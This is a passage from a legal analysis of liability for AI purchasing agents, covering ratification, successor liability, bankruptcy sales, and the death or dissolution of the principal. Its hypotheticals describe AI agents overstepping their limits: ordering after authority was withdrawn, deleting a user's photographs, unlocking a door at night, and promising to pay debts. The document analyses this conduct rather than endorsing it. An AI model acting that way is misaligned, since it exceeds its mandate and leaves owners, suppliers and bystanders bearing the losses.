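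The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) reached the opposite result. USA Funds owned student loans and hired Navient to manage them, and Navient hired debt collectors. Shyriaa Henderson said that the collectors had repeatedly made automated calls to a number she had never given them. USA Funds' own audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 had found collectors calling numbers that borrowers hadn't agreed to. USA Funds recommended corrective action, but it didn't object when Navient kept using the same collectors, and it kept accepting the loan payments they brought in. The court held that a jury could find that USA Funds knew of the unlawful calls or had chosen not to find out.

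Judge Bybee dissented. He pointed out that the audits might have recorded nothing worse than wrong numbers, and that USA Funds had asked Navient to fix the problems it found. He thought the majority had in effect made USA Funds strictly liable. The majority only sent the case back for trial, so its decision doesn't establish that USA Funds had ratified anything.

A wholesaler whose staff never open the agent's logs, and who have seen nothing odd, is in much the same position as Click Media. If the ordering system emails the manager a report headed "three orders after authority withdrawn" and she deletes it unread, the wholesaler is closer to USA Funds. Knight Capital's 97 emails about Power Peg fall somewhere between, since they mentioned the fault but nobody had designed them as alerts. Keeping staff away from the logs wouldn't be safe, because the majority in *Henderson* treated the absence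 of compliance checks as evidence that USA Funds had arranged to stay ignorant.

### Leaving the agent running

Suppose the manager learns on Wednesday that the agent placed an unauthorised order on Tuesday, and she doesn't switch it off. On Thursday it orders again. Ratification applies to past acts, so approving Tuesday's order doesn't by itself approve Thursday's. But her inaction can create authority for Thursday's order.

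A human agent whose employer has knowingly let similar acts pass may reasonably believe that the employer wants more of them. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that an AI agent could also gain implied authority if its user repeatedly lets it do a kind of task without intervening. Software can't hold a belief in the legal sense, so the supplier's belief is a better basis for binding the user. If the wholesaler pays for Tuesday's order without comment, the supplier can reasonably expect it to honour Thursday's. A supplier that doesn't know about the payment can't rely on it.

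For harmful acts, the deployer's response matters more. In *Hodgin v. UTC*, which the Ninth Circuit contrasted with *Henderson*, manufacturers received complaints about their retailers' telephone marketing, investigated them and ended the offending retailers' contracts. A deployer that cancels the agent's credential the day it discovers the problem has done the equivalent, but one that complains to its software supplier and lets the agent continue risks a jury inferring consent. DeMott notes that ratifying an agent's wrong can also expose an American principal to punitive damages.

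### Supplier B's half-sold goods

Suppose B's goods reach the wholesaler's warehouse and staff sell half of them before anyone notices the order. The manager then finds the order, reads its terms, and keeps the other half. B probably has a binding contract anyway through apparent authority, so ratification matters mainly if B can't establish that authority, for example because nobody at B read the wholesaler's website.

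Selling the first half probably did not ratify anything. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), Martin sent Clary to buy back Hickman's interest in a house for $75. Clary also promised, without authority, that Martin would pay a $147 debt of Hickman's. Martin took possession, sold the house, and learned of the promise about eighteen months later. He did not have to pay the debt, because by then he could no longer return the property.

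B would answer that the wholesaler had a warning that Martin lacked, because somebody unloaded $15,000 of goods from a company the wholesaler had never dealt with. But new suppliers are normal for a wholesaler, and the warehouse staff may not have known that the agent had lost its authority. Unless the delivery looked strange to the people who handled it, I think the wholesaler has the better argument.

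Once the manager has read the order, she can no longer say she didn't know about it. If she then puts the remaining goods back on sale, she ratifies the whole order, because she can't ratify only part of it. The wholesaler then owes the full $15,000, including the price of the goods it sold before she knew about the order. This may feel harsh, but she could have rejected the whole order, offered to return what was left and paid for what had been sold.

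The amount at stake depends on the market price. If the goods were worth only $12,000, a wholesaler that rejected the order would return half of them and probably owe about $6,000 for the rest, leaving it $3,000 better off than if it ratified. If they were worth $18,000, the wholesaler would want to ratify quickly, and B would want to withdraw first.

Keeping the goods doesn't always amount to acceptance. If the manager stacks them in a corner and asks B to collect them, she hasn't treated them as the wholesaler's own. But if she leaves them there for two months without writing to B, a court could well take her silence as acceptance.

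### Thousands of small purchases

In a paper, Hoffman and Bridget McCormack imagine a "ratification class action" in which a purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. B's kettles were all part of one order, but these purchases are separate contracts. The rule against partial ratification applies within a single transaction, so a deployer could in principle approve 11,000 purchases and reject the other 1,000.

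A supplier with several orders would try to show that they were all one deal. It would have a good argument if the orders fell under one framework agreement or earned a discount that depended on the total. A buyer that made 500 purchases to get a ten per cent discount can't keep the best 400 at the discounted price. *lawx.in's Section 199 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* similarly provides that someone who ratifies one unauthorised act ratifies the whole transaction it was part of.

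Accepting only some of the contracts is risky even when they are separate. If the deployer pays one supplier for forty orders and refuses ten identical ones, the forty payments are evidence that the agent had authority to place the other ten. Approving everything at once is no safer, because a manager who clicks "approve all" on 12,000 lines knows that she hasn't read them and so has probably accepted the risk of whatever they contain.

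Scale also makes the option that worries DeMott far more valuable. A deployer could use a spreadsheet to sort the weekend's purchases by how prices had moved and reject only those that had lost money. Suppliers can limit this by withdrawing before the deployer decides, but a small supplier owed $80 may never learn that the purchase was unauthorised.

### How to avoid ratifying by accident

A deployer that discovers unauthorised orders should first cancel the agent's credential. A named person should then check the logs, deliveries and invoices since the withdrawal and list each transaction separately. Staff should set the goods aside and stop selling them until someone decides what to do.

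The wholesaler also needs to stop automatic payments. If its accounting software pays B's invoice before any person has seen the order, the wholesaler lacks the knowledge that ratification requires, but B will reasonably think the order has been approved. Under § 4.08, if B then relies on that to its detriment, for example by turning away another buyer, the wholesaler may be unable to deny that it ratified. The same could happen if an AI assistant thanks B for the delivery.

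To reject an order, the deployer should promptly write to the supplier, reject the whole order, and offer to return the goods and pay for any it has already sold. To keep an order, it should read the terms and accept in writing before the supplier withdraws. If it keeps a bad bargain only to limit its losses, it should record that reason. Under § 4.02, ratifying to avoid a loss doesn't release a human agent from the principal's claims, and a deployer that hopes to recover from its software supplier will want to make the same argument.

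Venable recommends human approval for high-risk acts, audit logs, and controls that stop agents from running beyond their intended use. Logs help only if somebody reads them and acts on them, because a report that the manager has opened is good evidence of what she knew. A supplier that suspects an agent has lost its authority should ask the deployer to confirm or reject the order by a fixed date, and say that the supplier will withdraw if it gets no reply.

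## Who answers after an agent is sold or handed over

A supplier chasing a late payment may find that the people it used to deal with have gone. If only an employee has left, little changes legally. But the business may have a new owner, who runs the same agent from the same warehouse and denies owing the old bills. Whether the new owner owes them depends mostly on how it bought the business.

### When the employee who built the agent leaves

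Suppose the manager who set up the wholesaler's purchasing agent resigns, and the agent keeps ordering. The wholesaler is still the principal. The manager wrote the agent's instructions as part of her job, so its permission to order came from the firm and doesn't end when she leaves, just as the people she hired keep their jobs. Nobody has withdrawn that permission, so the wholesaler owes for what the agent orders.

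The wholesaler may have lost practical control of the agent, though. Perhaps nobody else knows how often it runs, or the employee who left set it up through her own subscription with an AI company, so the wholesaler's administrators can't switch it off. That doesn't help the wholesaler against a supplier, because the wholesaler put her in charge of purchasing and a court would probably treat it as knowing what she knew about the purchases. If the agent later does harm that monitoring could have prevented, a claimant can also point out that the wholesaler let her leave without asking what she had running.

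If the agent uses the manager's accounts, a supplier can treat her as the buyer on orders that carry only her name. She isn't a party to orders that name the wholesaler. If she kept the password and nobody told the supplier that she had left, she could use the agent to buy things for herself and the wholesaler might have to pay, as the jeweller did in *Summers v Solomon*.

### How a buyer can end up with the seller's debts

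In a share sale, the buyer acquires the company itself, along with its debts. If the wholesaler owed Supplier A $40,000 on Friday and its owner sold the shares over the weekend, the wholesaler still owes $40,000 on Monday. In a merger, the surviving company is responsible for the debts of both companies. In an asset sale, the buyer purchases assets such as the company's inventory, brand and purchasing agent, and the selling company keeps its debts. The law firm Stradley Ronon (2026) describes the buyer's ability to limit the liabilities it takes on as a key advantage of buying assets.

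American courts generally make a buyer of assets liable for the seller's debts only if the buyer agreed to take them on, the deal was really a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the parties arranged the sale to escape the debts. None of these exceptions applied in *Ray v. Alad Corp*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1977. Alad, a ladder maker, sold its factory, stock, name and customer lists in July 1968 for a little over $207,000 and dissolved in August. The buyer put the business into a new company, also called Alad Corporation, which closed the factory for about a week to count the stock and then made the same ladders with the same workers. Customers had no way to tell that the business had changed hands.

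The buyer had agreed only to pay for materials that the old company had ordered in the regular course of business and to fill its customers' outstanding orders. Such a promise matters to an AI agent's suppliers because the buyer takes on the agent's open orders. It's arguable whether that includes orders the agent placed after its authority ended. An order for ordinary stock from a regular supplier looks like the regular course of business, so a buyer that wants to exclude orders placed after that point should say so in the contract.

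A *de facto* merger is a deal that has the effect of a merger but isn't called one. The California court gave two examples. In one, the buyer takes everything and provides nothing that could go to the seller's creditors. In the other, it pays entirely in its own shares, which the seller promptly passes to its shareholders as it closes down. Alad's buyer paid in cash and by promissory note, so there was no *de facto* merger. Ohio's Supreme Court also found none in a cash sale by a company that didn't dissolve, according to Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026). Under Pennsylvania's test, courts consider whether ownership continued, whether the seller closed down, whether the buyer took on the debts it needed to keep the business running, and whether the managers, staff, premises and operations stayed the same. Kelley and Milliron illustrate the test with a contractor who wanted the buyer of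 a customer's assets to pay his old invoices, which is what Supplier A would want.

Mere continuation, as Chambers describes it, means that the buyer is the seller under another name. In California the claimant must show that the seller's creditors didn't get the benefit of a fair price, or that the two companies shared officers, directors or shareholders. Indiana requires shared ownership. In *New Nello Operating Co., Inc. v. CompressAir*, a lower court had relied on the fact that the entire management team kept the same jobs at the new company. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed in 2021 because the two companies didn't have the same owners.

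New York has been more generous to creditors. West, in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, describes the Hunter Boot case, in which two buyers acquired a boot company's assets but neither took over its lease. The landlord sued them for all the unpaid rent. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but in 2025 an appeals court let it go to trial on the theory that the buyers might be a mere continuation of the boot company.

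The evidence of fraud is usually the price and timing of the sale. If the wholesaler's owner sold the business to her brother's company for a tenth of its value in the week Supplier A sued, a court could let A collect from the brother's company. Nobody suggested that the original Alad had sold its business to escape its debts, and it certified that it had paid those it knew about.

An agent that the buyer leaves unchanged could count as evidence of continuity, because it writes to the same suppliers, has their past prices on record and signs with the same name. According to Reed Smith's *Successor Liability in PE*, the outcome often depends on how closely the business resembles what it was before the sale. A judge who thinks that way might treat the agent like a purchasing department that stayed on. In Indiana the agent would make no difference, because its long service doesn't show who owns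 the company.

### The product-line rule

In March 1969, Herbert Ray fell from a ladder made by the original Alad company, which had dissolved more than six months earlier. Under the usual rules, the new Alad, which had bought the business, owed him nothing. The court made a further exception, now called the product-line rule. A company that buys a manufacturing business and keeps making the same line of products, as the new Alad had, is strictly liable for defects in the units its predecessor made.

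The court reasoned that the sale had in practice destroyed Ray's claim against the original manufacturer. That company had no duty to set money aside for future accidents, and insurance usually covers only accidents during the policy period. The new company had the designs, records and staff it needed to estimate how many old ladders might fail, and it could cover the cost through the price of new ones. It was also profiting from the Alad name's reputation, which the original company couldn't have built without being liable for its ladders.

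Most states haven't followed California. In *Tabor v. The Metal Ware Corp* (2007), a couple had bought a food dehydrator in 1996, not knowing that its manufacturer had recalled the model as a fire hazard. The manufacturer sold the product line in 1997 under a contract that excluded product liability. A fire destroyed the couple's house the following year, and they blamed the dehydrator. The Utah Supreme Court declined to adopt either the product-line rule or a related theory from Michigan, which holds the buyer of a business liable if it keeps the business going much as before and presents itself as the same enterprise. The judges thought the four traditional exceptions protected consumers well enough, and that the legislature could add to them.

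California has kept the rule narrow too. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc.* (1999), the California Court of Appeal refused to extend the rule to negligence. A landslide had damaged an apartment complex, and the owner accused geotechnical engineers of carelessly certifying the site. The owner sued a company that had bought all of one engineering firm's assets.

The rule doesn't help Supplier A, because Supplier A wants payment for kettles and the wholesaler didn't make the agent. It could matter when a developer sells its business. Suppose the developer of the home assistant that deleted a man's photographs after he cancelled it had sold the product to a rival and dissolved before the deletion. In California, the man could argue that the rival had taken the developer's place, though he would first have to persuade the court that a hosted agent is a product. He may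 not need the rule, because a hosted agent, unlike a ladder, works only while somebody runs it. If the rival was running the agent when it deleted the photographs, he could sue the rival for its own carelessness. In the EU, a rival that had substantially modified the agent would count as its manufacturer.

### A buyer's own duty to warn

A buyer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger in products it didn't make. Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) applies if the buyer agrees to maintain or repair the seller's old products, or forms a similar relationship with the seller's customers from which it could profit. The buyer must then warn those customers if a reasonable company would. That depends on whether the buyer knows or ought to know of a substantial risk of injury or property damage, whether it can identify and reach people who are unaware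 of the risk, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the effort of warning them. The Utah Supreme Court adopted § 13 in the dehydrator case. The contract excluding product liability didn't protect the buyer there, because it bound only the buyer and seller.

A federal judge in Georgia has had to consider whether § 13 applies in Florida, which hasn't adopted it. Women sued after their Paragard contraceptive devices broke. The drug company Teva had made and sold the devices, but CooperSurgical bought the product in November 2017, after doctors had implanted the women's devices and before the breaks came to light. In November 2025 the judge asked for further argument on whether a warning from CooperSurgical could have made any difference. Yeary (2025), writing for a blog that sides with manufacturers, thinks it plainly couldn't have, because the doctors had chosen the device years earlier.

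Yeary's objection is strong for an implant but much weaker for an AI agent. A user who learns that the agent deletes files can switch it off before its next run, and the new owner of a hosted service can email every account holder.

It's harder to say what the buyer of an agent knows. When General Motors (GM) went bankrupt in 2009, a new company, New GM, bought most of its business. According to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), Judge Jesse Furman pointed to evidence that New GM had "actual knowledge" of a dangerous ignition switch defect when it acquired the assets. An agent's memory could have a similar effect. If it contains a note that the agent once unlocked a customer's front door at 3 a.m., the buyer has that note from the first day, even if nobody reads it, and a court could well say that the buyer ought to have known. Section 13 covers harm to people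 and property, so it wouldn't help a supplier with an unpaid invoice.

### Acts before the sale, acts after it, and old instructions

A buyer of the wholesaler's assets gets an agent with two years of memory, a set of instructions and several working credentials. The seller answers for orders the agent placed before the sale, unless one of the exceptions applies. A company formed after an order was placed can't ratify that order.

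The buyer is the deployer for anything the agent does after the sale, because it chose to leave the software running and it receives the goods. But the seller may be liable as well. The agent may still have instructions to buy for the seller, and the suppliers' records still list it under the seller's name. A supplier that hasn't heard about the sale can rely on the agent's lingering apparent authority, so if the buyer doesn't pay, the seller may be billed for goods it never received. A letter to each supplier before the handover would prevent this.

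Some orders begin before the sale and are confirmed after it. The agent might reserve 400 kettles through a broker on Thursday, the day before the sale closes, and the broker's software might confirm the purchase on Monday. If the buyer had promised to pay for materials already on order, as in *Alad*, it would probably be responsible. Without that promise, the parties would have to argue about whether the reservation had already bound the seller.

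An agent's old instructions can cause trouble long after it is sold. Suppose the seller once told the agent, during a shortage, to accept whatever price a particular supplier asked. The seller's staff kept an eye on this, but the buyer never reads the instruction, and six months after the sale the agent agrees to pay double for kettles. The buyer owes the supplier that price, because the supplier received an ordinary acceptance from the buyer's own system. The buyer might recover the excess from the seller if the sale contract required the seller to disclose all the agent's instructions. Otherwise the buyer probably bears the loss, since it could have read the instructions in a few minutes.

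A seller can still be liable after the sale if its careless set-up injures someone. For example, a seller might have connected the agent to the loading-bay doors and turned off the sensor that checks for people. If a door hits a delivery driver after the sale, the driver could sue both companies. The seller would argue that the buyer had time to find the setting, and that argument gets stronger the longer the buyer runs the agent.

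The agent can also make the buyer appear to have taken on the seller's debts. Suppose its memory includes an unpaid invoice from Supplier A. If A asks about the invoice, the agent may reply, as it did before the sale, that payment will follow on the 30th. A would then say that the buyer had agreed to pay the seller's debt. The buyer can answer that its purchasing software has no authority to take on somebody else's debts, and that A gave nothing in return for the promise. That answer is less convincing if A kept supplying goods because of the reply. A careful buyer would mark the old invoices as the seller's before running the agent for the first time.

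### Why the seller's permissions don't pass to the buyer

If a cleaning firm with the keys to forty houses sells its business, it can hand over the keys, and they will still open the doors. But the householders gave permission to the old firm, so the new firm has to ask them for permission.

An agent's credentials keep working after a sale, because the supplier's server has no record of the sale and goes on renewing the agent's access. In a share sale this is usually fine, because the company that received the permission is still the one using it, though some contracts end when control of a company changes. A buyer of assets needs the supplier's agreement, either to take over the seller's account or to open its own.

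A buyer may also acquire an agent without the right to use its data or model. Jimerson Birr's *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation* (2026) explains that privacy policies, contracts and other people's rights may still determine whether a buyer can use the company records it acquires. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* notes that licences for downloadable models often restrict how the licensee uses them, and that a sale of the business may end the licence or reopen its terms. So a buyer could end up with an agent's memory and instructions but no right to run the model.

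If the buyer's agent uses the seller's account anyway, a supplier that fills the order can still claim the price. Whether the buyer has also broken computer access law is less clear. PYMNTS contrasts *Power Ventures*, the Facebook case, with *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which the Ninth Circuit found that collecting data from public pages with no login isn't access "without authorization". An ordering account sits behind a login, so *hiQ* doesn't help the buyer. The buyer can plausibly say it thought the account came with the business, but only until the supplier objects.

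Permissions from customers are more delicate. Suppose several shops let the wholesaler's agent read their sales records so it could restock their shelves. The buyer turns out to own a rival chain of shops, and the agent keeps reading the records every night. The shops agreed to share their figures with a wholesaler and would surely have refused a competitor, so they could bring claims against the buyer for using confidential information and against the wholesaler for handing over the access.

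Cancelling every credential when the sale closes and requesting new ones would avoid these problems, but the agent couldn't order anything until the new ones arrived. Instead, the parties can agree with the suppliers that the seller will keep its accounts open for a few weeks and place orders for the buyer. That way stock keeps arriving and everyone knows whose orders they are.

### Supplier A's invoice after a $2 million sale

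Suppose the wholesaler's business, including the agent, is sold for $2 million while Supplier A's $40,000 is still unpaid. Supplier A's position depends on how the sale is structured.

| The deal | Who owes A the $40,000 |
|---|---|
| The owners sell their shares in the wholesaler | The wholesaler, under its new owners |
| The wholesaler sells its assets for $2 million in cash | The wholesaler |
| The same, but the buyer agrees to pay for stock already ordered | Both, unless A agrees to release the wholesaler |
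| The buyer pays in its own shares, the wholesaler passes them to its owners and dissolves | Probably the buyer as well, because the deal was a *de facto* merger |
| A new company with the same owners takes the assets for $200,000 | Probably the new company as well, as a continuation of the wholesaler or because of fraud |

After an ordinary cash sale, the wholesaler has $2 million and can easily pay A. But if the wholesaler's bank has a claim on everything the company owns and takes $1.95 million, only $50,000 is left for the other creditors, who are owed $500,000 in total. Each gets ten cents on the dollar, so A receives $4,000 and looks for a way to sue the buyer.

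A's claim would probably fail in California, since the price was fair and went to a creditor. Indiana would require the buyer and seller to have common owners. A's best chance is in New York, because the Hunter Boot landlord was also an ordinary creditor with an unpaid bill, though that landlord has won only the right to a trial. A could argue that the same agent was still ordering the same kettles for the same shelves.

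The kettles may still be in the warehouse and pass to the buyer with the rest of the stock. The buyer would ordinarily own them outright, so A couldn't simply collect them. But the wholesaler could no longer dispute the order, because it has sold the goods as its own.

### Bankruptcy sales "free and clear"

A bankrupt company can offer a buyer more protection. Under section 363(f) of the US Bankruptcy Code, a court can approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property. The sale must meet at least one of five conditions (Troutman Pepper, 2023): other law permits such a sale, the interest's holder consents, the price exceeds all the liens on the property, there is a genuine dispute about the interest, or a court could make the holder accept money instead. Most bankruptcy courts hold that these interests include claims that the buyer is liable as the seller's successor.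 In those courts, a buyer can take over the wholesaler's whole business without worrying about *de facto* mergers.

GM's bankruptcy tested how far that protection goes. In July 2009 a court approved the sale of most of the business to New GM, which the US Treasury controlled. New GM accepted fifteen categories of Old GM's liabilities and bought the business free and clear of the rest. In 2014 New GM began recalling cars because a nudge to the key could turn off the ignition and disable the airbags. Old GM's engineers had known of problems with the switch before the sale. Drivers sued New GM, which argued that the sale order protected it from claims for an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion in economic losses and claims over accidents before the sale.

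In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided that a sale order can bar claims that flow from the seller's ownership of the assets and arise from what the seller did before the bankruptcy. The claimants must also be identifiable through some contact with the seller. Old GM's sale order therefore covered claims by people who had crashed before the sale and by owners whose cars had lost value. It didn't cover claims about the conduct of New GM, the buyer, or claims by people who bought Old GM cars second-hand after the sale without knowing about the defect.

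Even claims covered by the order survived, because Old GM hadn't given proper notice. A bankrupt company must write to anyone whose claim it knows about or would discover with reasonable diligence, and newspaper notices are enough only for the rest. Old GM knew about the switch, or would have known if it had followed up the complaints. Federal law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first owners, but it hadn't notified them directly. The court thought a letter might have changed the deal, because state attorneys general who did take part had persuaded New GM to accept claims under the "lemon laws" on faulty cars.

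This ruling gives anyone selling a bankrupt company's agent a strong reason to read its logs. If the wholesaler went bankrupt, A's invoice would be in the accounts, so A would get a letter and have to claim from the wholesaler's remaining money. But a purchase from Supplier B might appear only in a log that nobody had opened. Because the log contains B's name and address and reading it wouldn't take extraordinary effort, B could argue that a published notice wasn't enough. If a court agreed, the buyer might have to defend B's claim despite the sale order.

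A free-and-clear order also doesn't give the buyer permissions that the seller couldn't transfer. Under *11 U.S.C. § 363 Use, Sale, Or Lease of Property*, if a company's privacy policy prohibits it from passing on personal data, its trustee can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and held a hearing. The rule protects people who buy for themselves or their households, so it matters more for a retailer's shopping assistant than for the wholesaler's agent. In *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company formerly called 23andMe, the judge in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri examined which privacy policy applied and whether state laws on genetic data restricted the sale. An agent's memory could raise the same questions if it records what a customer asked about her health.

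### Deals that hire the staff and license the technology

Some large technology companies now get what they want from an AI startup without buying its shares or its business. In 2024 nearly all of Inflection AI's seventy employees resigned together to join Microsoft, which paid Inflection $650 million. Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, reports that Inflection then appointed new leaders and changed direction, while Microsoft pursued Inflection's old mission. According to Obhan and Chimni (2026), in *The company is not the capability*, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion in July 2025 in a deal with the coding startup Windsurf that did not give Google ownership of the company.

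In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside, which builds AI models, $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its model-building software, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. Nvidia is also offering jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and investing $1 billion in the remaining company. Poolside told investors in a letter that the deal is "not an acquisition". Dina counts two similar Nvidia deals, one for about $900 million with the hardware startup Enfabrica and one for $20 billion with the chip company Groq in December 2025.

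A customer harmed by an agent from one of these startups would probably have to sue the startup. The big company usually paid cash and the startup didn't dissolve, as in the Ohio case about *de facto* mergers. A minority stake also doesn't give the two companies the same owners. The product-line rule fits poorly too, because Ray had nobody else to sue, and the Supreme Court of California distinguished an earlier case in which the manufacturer still existed and had substantial assets.

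But the startup may be less able to deal with the claim. The Federation of American Scientists observes that such deals often hollow out the company left behind. If the engineers who understood an agent have left, nobody may be able to find the fault or work out which customers still run the agent. The startup may not keep the licence money either. Poolside plans to distribute its $6 billion to investors by the end of 2027. Its founders are staying, and Nvidia's investment values it at $12 billion before the new money, but a smaller company that paid out everything would leave its customers in a position much like Ray's.

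Regulators are interested in these deals for competition reasons. Barron, Fjeld and Teo report that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson signalled in January 2026 that the agency was watching them more closely. Fridman argues that the deals amount to acquisitions of assets, so competition authorities can review them. A court could accept that argument and still not hold Microsoft or Nvidia responsible for the startup's old agents, because a buyer of assets doesn't ordinarily take on the seller's liabilities. A customer would have a better case if the startup had paid out the licence money and closed, and the big company had kept running the same agent for the same customers.

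### Rulings and contract terms that would settle the open points

The Hunter Boot trial should show how much continuity a New York court requires before an ordinary creditor can collect from a buyer. It won't involve an AI agent, so a later court will still have to decide whether software that keeps running unchanged counts toward that continuity. On the duty to warn, the most useful decision would apply § 13 to a hosted agent, which would require the court to find that the agent is a product.

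A sale agreement could deal with credentials before the agent changes hands. It could list every account the agent can reach, name the person who will cancel or transfer each one, and set the exact time from which the agent's orders are the buyer's. Suppliers could require customers to report a sale before it closes, and suspend the account if they don't. These terms would also help a court decide what the buyer believed, since a buyer that had read them could hardly claim it thought the account was included in the sale.

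## Who answers when the principal is dead, dissolved, bankrupt or unknown

A buyer has reasons to look into an agent that comes with a business, but when a business ends without a buyer, nobody may look for months. The law still puts someone in charge of what the principal leaves behind, such as an executor after a death, the directors when a company is wound up, or a trustee in bankruptcy. A claimant first has to find that person and tell them about the agent. If nobody knows whose agent it was, the claimant can't identify that person.

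### When an individual principal dies

If the wholesaler is a company, it survives its owner's death and the agent's authority continues. Suppose instead that the wholesaler is a woman trading under her own name, and she dies on a Sunday. On Monday her agent orders $40,000 of kettles from Supplier A, which doesn't know she has died.

Older English law would probably leave A unpaid. In *Blades v Free* (1829), a man died abroad, and the woman who lived with him as his wife kept buying household goods before anyone in England knew he had died. The court held that his executor didn't have to pay for them, because his death had ended her authority at once. The American Law Institute's Restatement is more favorable to A. Under § 3.07(2), the principal's death ends an agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. The death also ends that authority as against any supplier that has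 notice, even if the agent does not.

Applying this to software is harder than applying the rule on revocation. When a living principal changes the agent's instructions or cancels its credential, a court can treat that change as notice, but a dead principal can do neither. If a court decided that software never has notice, the agent's authority to deal with each supplier could last until that supplier learned of the death. If it decided that the agent had notice once the model had processed a message about the death, a customer's condolence email might end the agent's authority. The most workable test is probably to end the authority when somebody able to stop the agent knows about both the death and the agent. For a sole trader without staff, that person is usually the executor, who may take weeks to learn of both.

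In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank keep paying a dead customer's cheques until it knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act on it. For ten days after the death, the bank can pay cheques the customer had already written even if it knows of the death, unless someone claiming an interest in the account tells it to stop. The drafters thought that no bank could check whether every customer was still alive. A supplier that takes orders automatically is in a similar position, and legislators could give it a similar grace period.

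Treating the agent as a tool usually helps suppliers, but here it could hurt A. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an offer lapses when the person who made it dies, even if the other side doesn't know. If the agent was only a tool, Monday's order was an offer from a woman who was already dead, so A had nothing to accept. The Restatement concedes that this rule fits badly with the modern practice of judging contracts by what the parties appear to intend, and a court might refuse to extend it to automated orders. If the court did extend it, A could still ask for the kettles back, or for their value if the estate had sold them.

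An order that binds the estate becomes one of its debts, which the executor should pay before the heirs receive anything. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that some states have adopted, a creditor whose claim arises after the death generally has until four months after the claim arises or one year after the death, whichever is later, to present it.

If the agent harms someone after the death, the claimant could blame the dead woman for setting up software with no end date, or the executor for leaving it on. The Probate Code makes executors personally liable for harm done while administering the estate only if they are personally at fault. An executor who has never heard of the agent is probably safe from personal liability, but one who sees its payments on a bank statement in March and lets it run until September probably isn't.

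The executor may not have the password to the dead user's account, but most states have adopted the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which lets an executor ask an online service to close it. The model text gives the service up to 60 days to comply, and an agent that orders every Monday could place eight more orders in that time. Writing to the suppliers and the bank is quicker, because a supplier that has notice of the death can no longer rely on the agent.

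Under § 3.13 of the Restatement, a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell pledged shares, survives the death of the person who gave it if the debt also survives.

### When a company dissolves

The Restatement has a different rule for companies. Under § 3.07(4), an agent's actual authority ends when the company ceases to exist, starts a process that will end its existence, or has its powers suspended, "except as provided by law". The subsection doesn't mention notice. If the wholesaler is a company that dissolves on Friday, its agent loses actual authority to buy new stock that day, although its instructions haven't changed. Suppliers that haven't heard about the dissolution can still rely on apparent authority.

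In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, a dissolved company continues to exist legally for three years, or longer if the Court of Chancery allows it. During that time it can sue, be sued, sell its property and pay its debts to wind up its affairs, but it can't carry on its old business. For example, it can sell its remaining kettles but usually can't order 400 more. A supplier that filled such an order without knowing of the dissolution can sue the company before this period ends, and the lawsuit can continue afterwards.

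By the time someone makes a claim against a dissolved company, its money may be with the shareholders. Before paying them, a Delaware company has to provide for the claims it knows about and for those that, on the facts it knows, will probably arise within ten years. An agent still running on live accounts is arguably such a fact, and directors who know about it risk personal liability if they pay out everything without providing for the resulting claims.

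If the company did follow the procedure, each shareholder owes at most a proportionate share of a claim, and never more than they received. Suppose the wholesaler paid out $500,000 and still owes A $40,000. A shareholder with a tenth of the shares received $50,000 but owes A only $4,000. A would have to pursue every shareholder to collect the full $40,000.

A dissolved company can sometimes still be liable after the three-year period. In *In re Krafft-Murphy Co.* (2013), people with asbestos claims sought payment from a dissolved contractor's old insurance policies. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the company's liability hadn't expired with the three-year period, and that the Court of Chancery could appoint a receiver so that the claims could proceed. The ruling would help someone injured by a dissolved company's agent only if a policy covered the injury, and most liability policies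 don't cover accidents that happen after they lapse.

Many small firms never formally dissolve. Their owners stop filing tax returns and the state suspends the company's powers, which ends an agent's actual authority under § 3.07(4). In California, a supplier that made a contract with a suspended company can ask a court to cancel the contract, but the company can't use its own suspension to get out of it.

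A company can also outlast all its members, for example when the only owner of a limited liability company dies. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that the uniform act on such companies dissolves one that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. He reads the act as letting the operating agreement change this. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever period the agreement sets. In principle an agreement could require the company to follow an AI agent's decisions indefinitely, though Fagan is unsure whether the law would allow this beyond the grace period.

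### When the principal is bankrupt

In an American reorganisation under Chapter 11, the existing managers usually stay in charge and the purchasing agent can keep buying ordinary stock. Suppliers that deliver after the filing get paid ahead of unsecured creditors whose claims predate it. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over the company's property to sell it, and can run the business only if the court agrees.

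An agent that keeps buying during a liquidation can leave a supplier worse off than it would be under the ordinary rules on apparent authority. Suppose the agent pays Supplier B $15,000 from the wholesaler's bank account a week after the filing. The Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee recover payments that neither the Code nor the court authorised. The bank has a defence if it made the payment in good faith without knowing of the bankruptcy, but B generally has no such defence. B would have to return the money and then claim for its goods.

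A trustee who leaves the agent running also takes on duties. Federal law requires trustees to manage property according to the state laws that would bind its owner. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a receiver running a bankrupt company's building negligently caused a fire that spread to the neighbours. The Supreme Court treated the neighbours' losses as a cost of the bankruptcy, which the estate pays before its ordinary debts. Someone the agent injured after the bankruptcy filing could ask for the same priority if the trustee had been careless.

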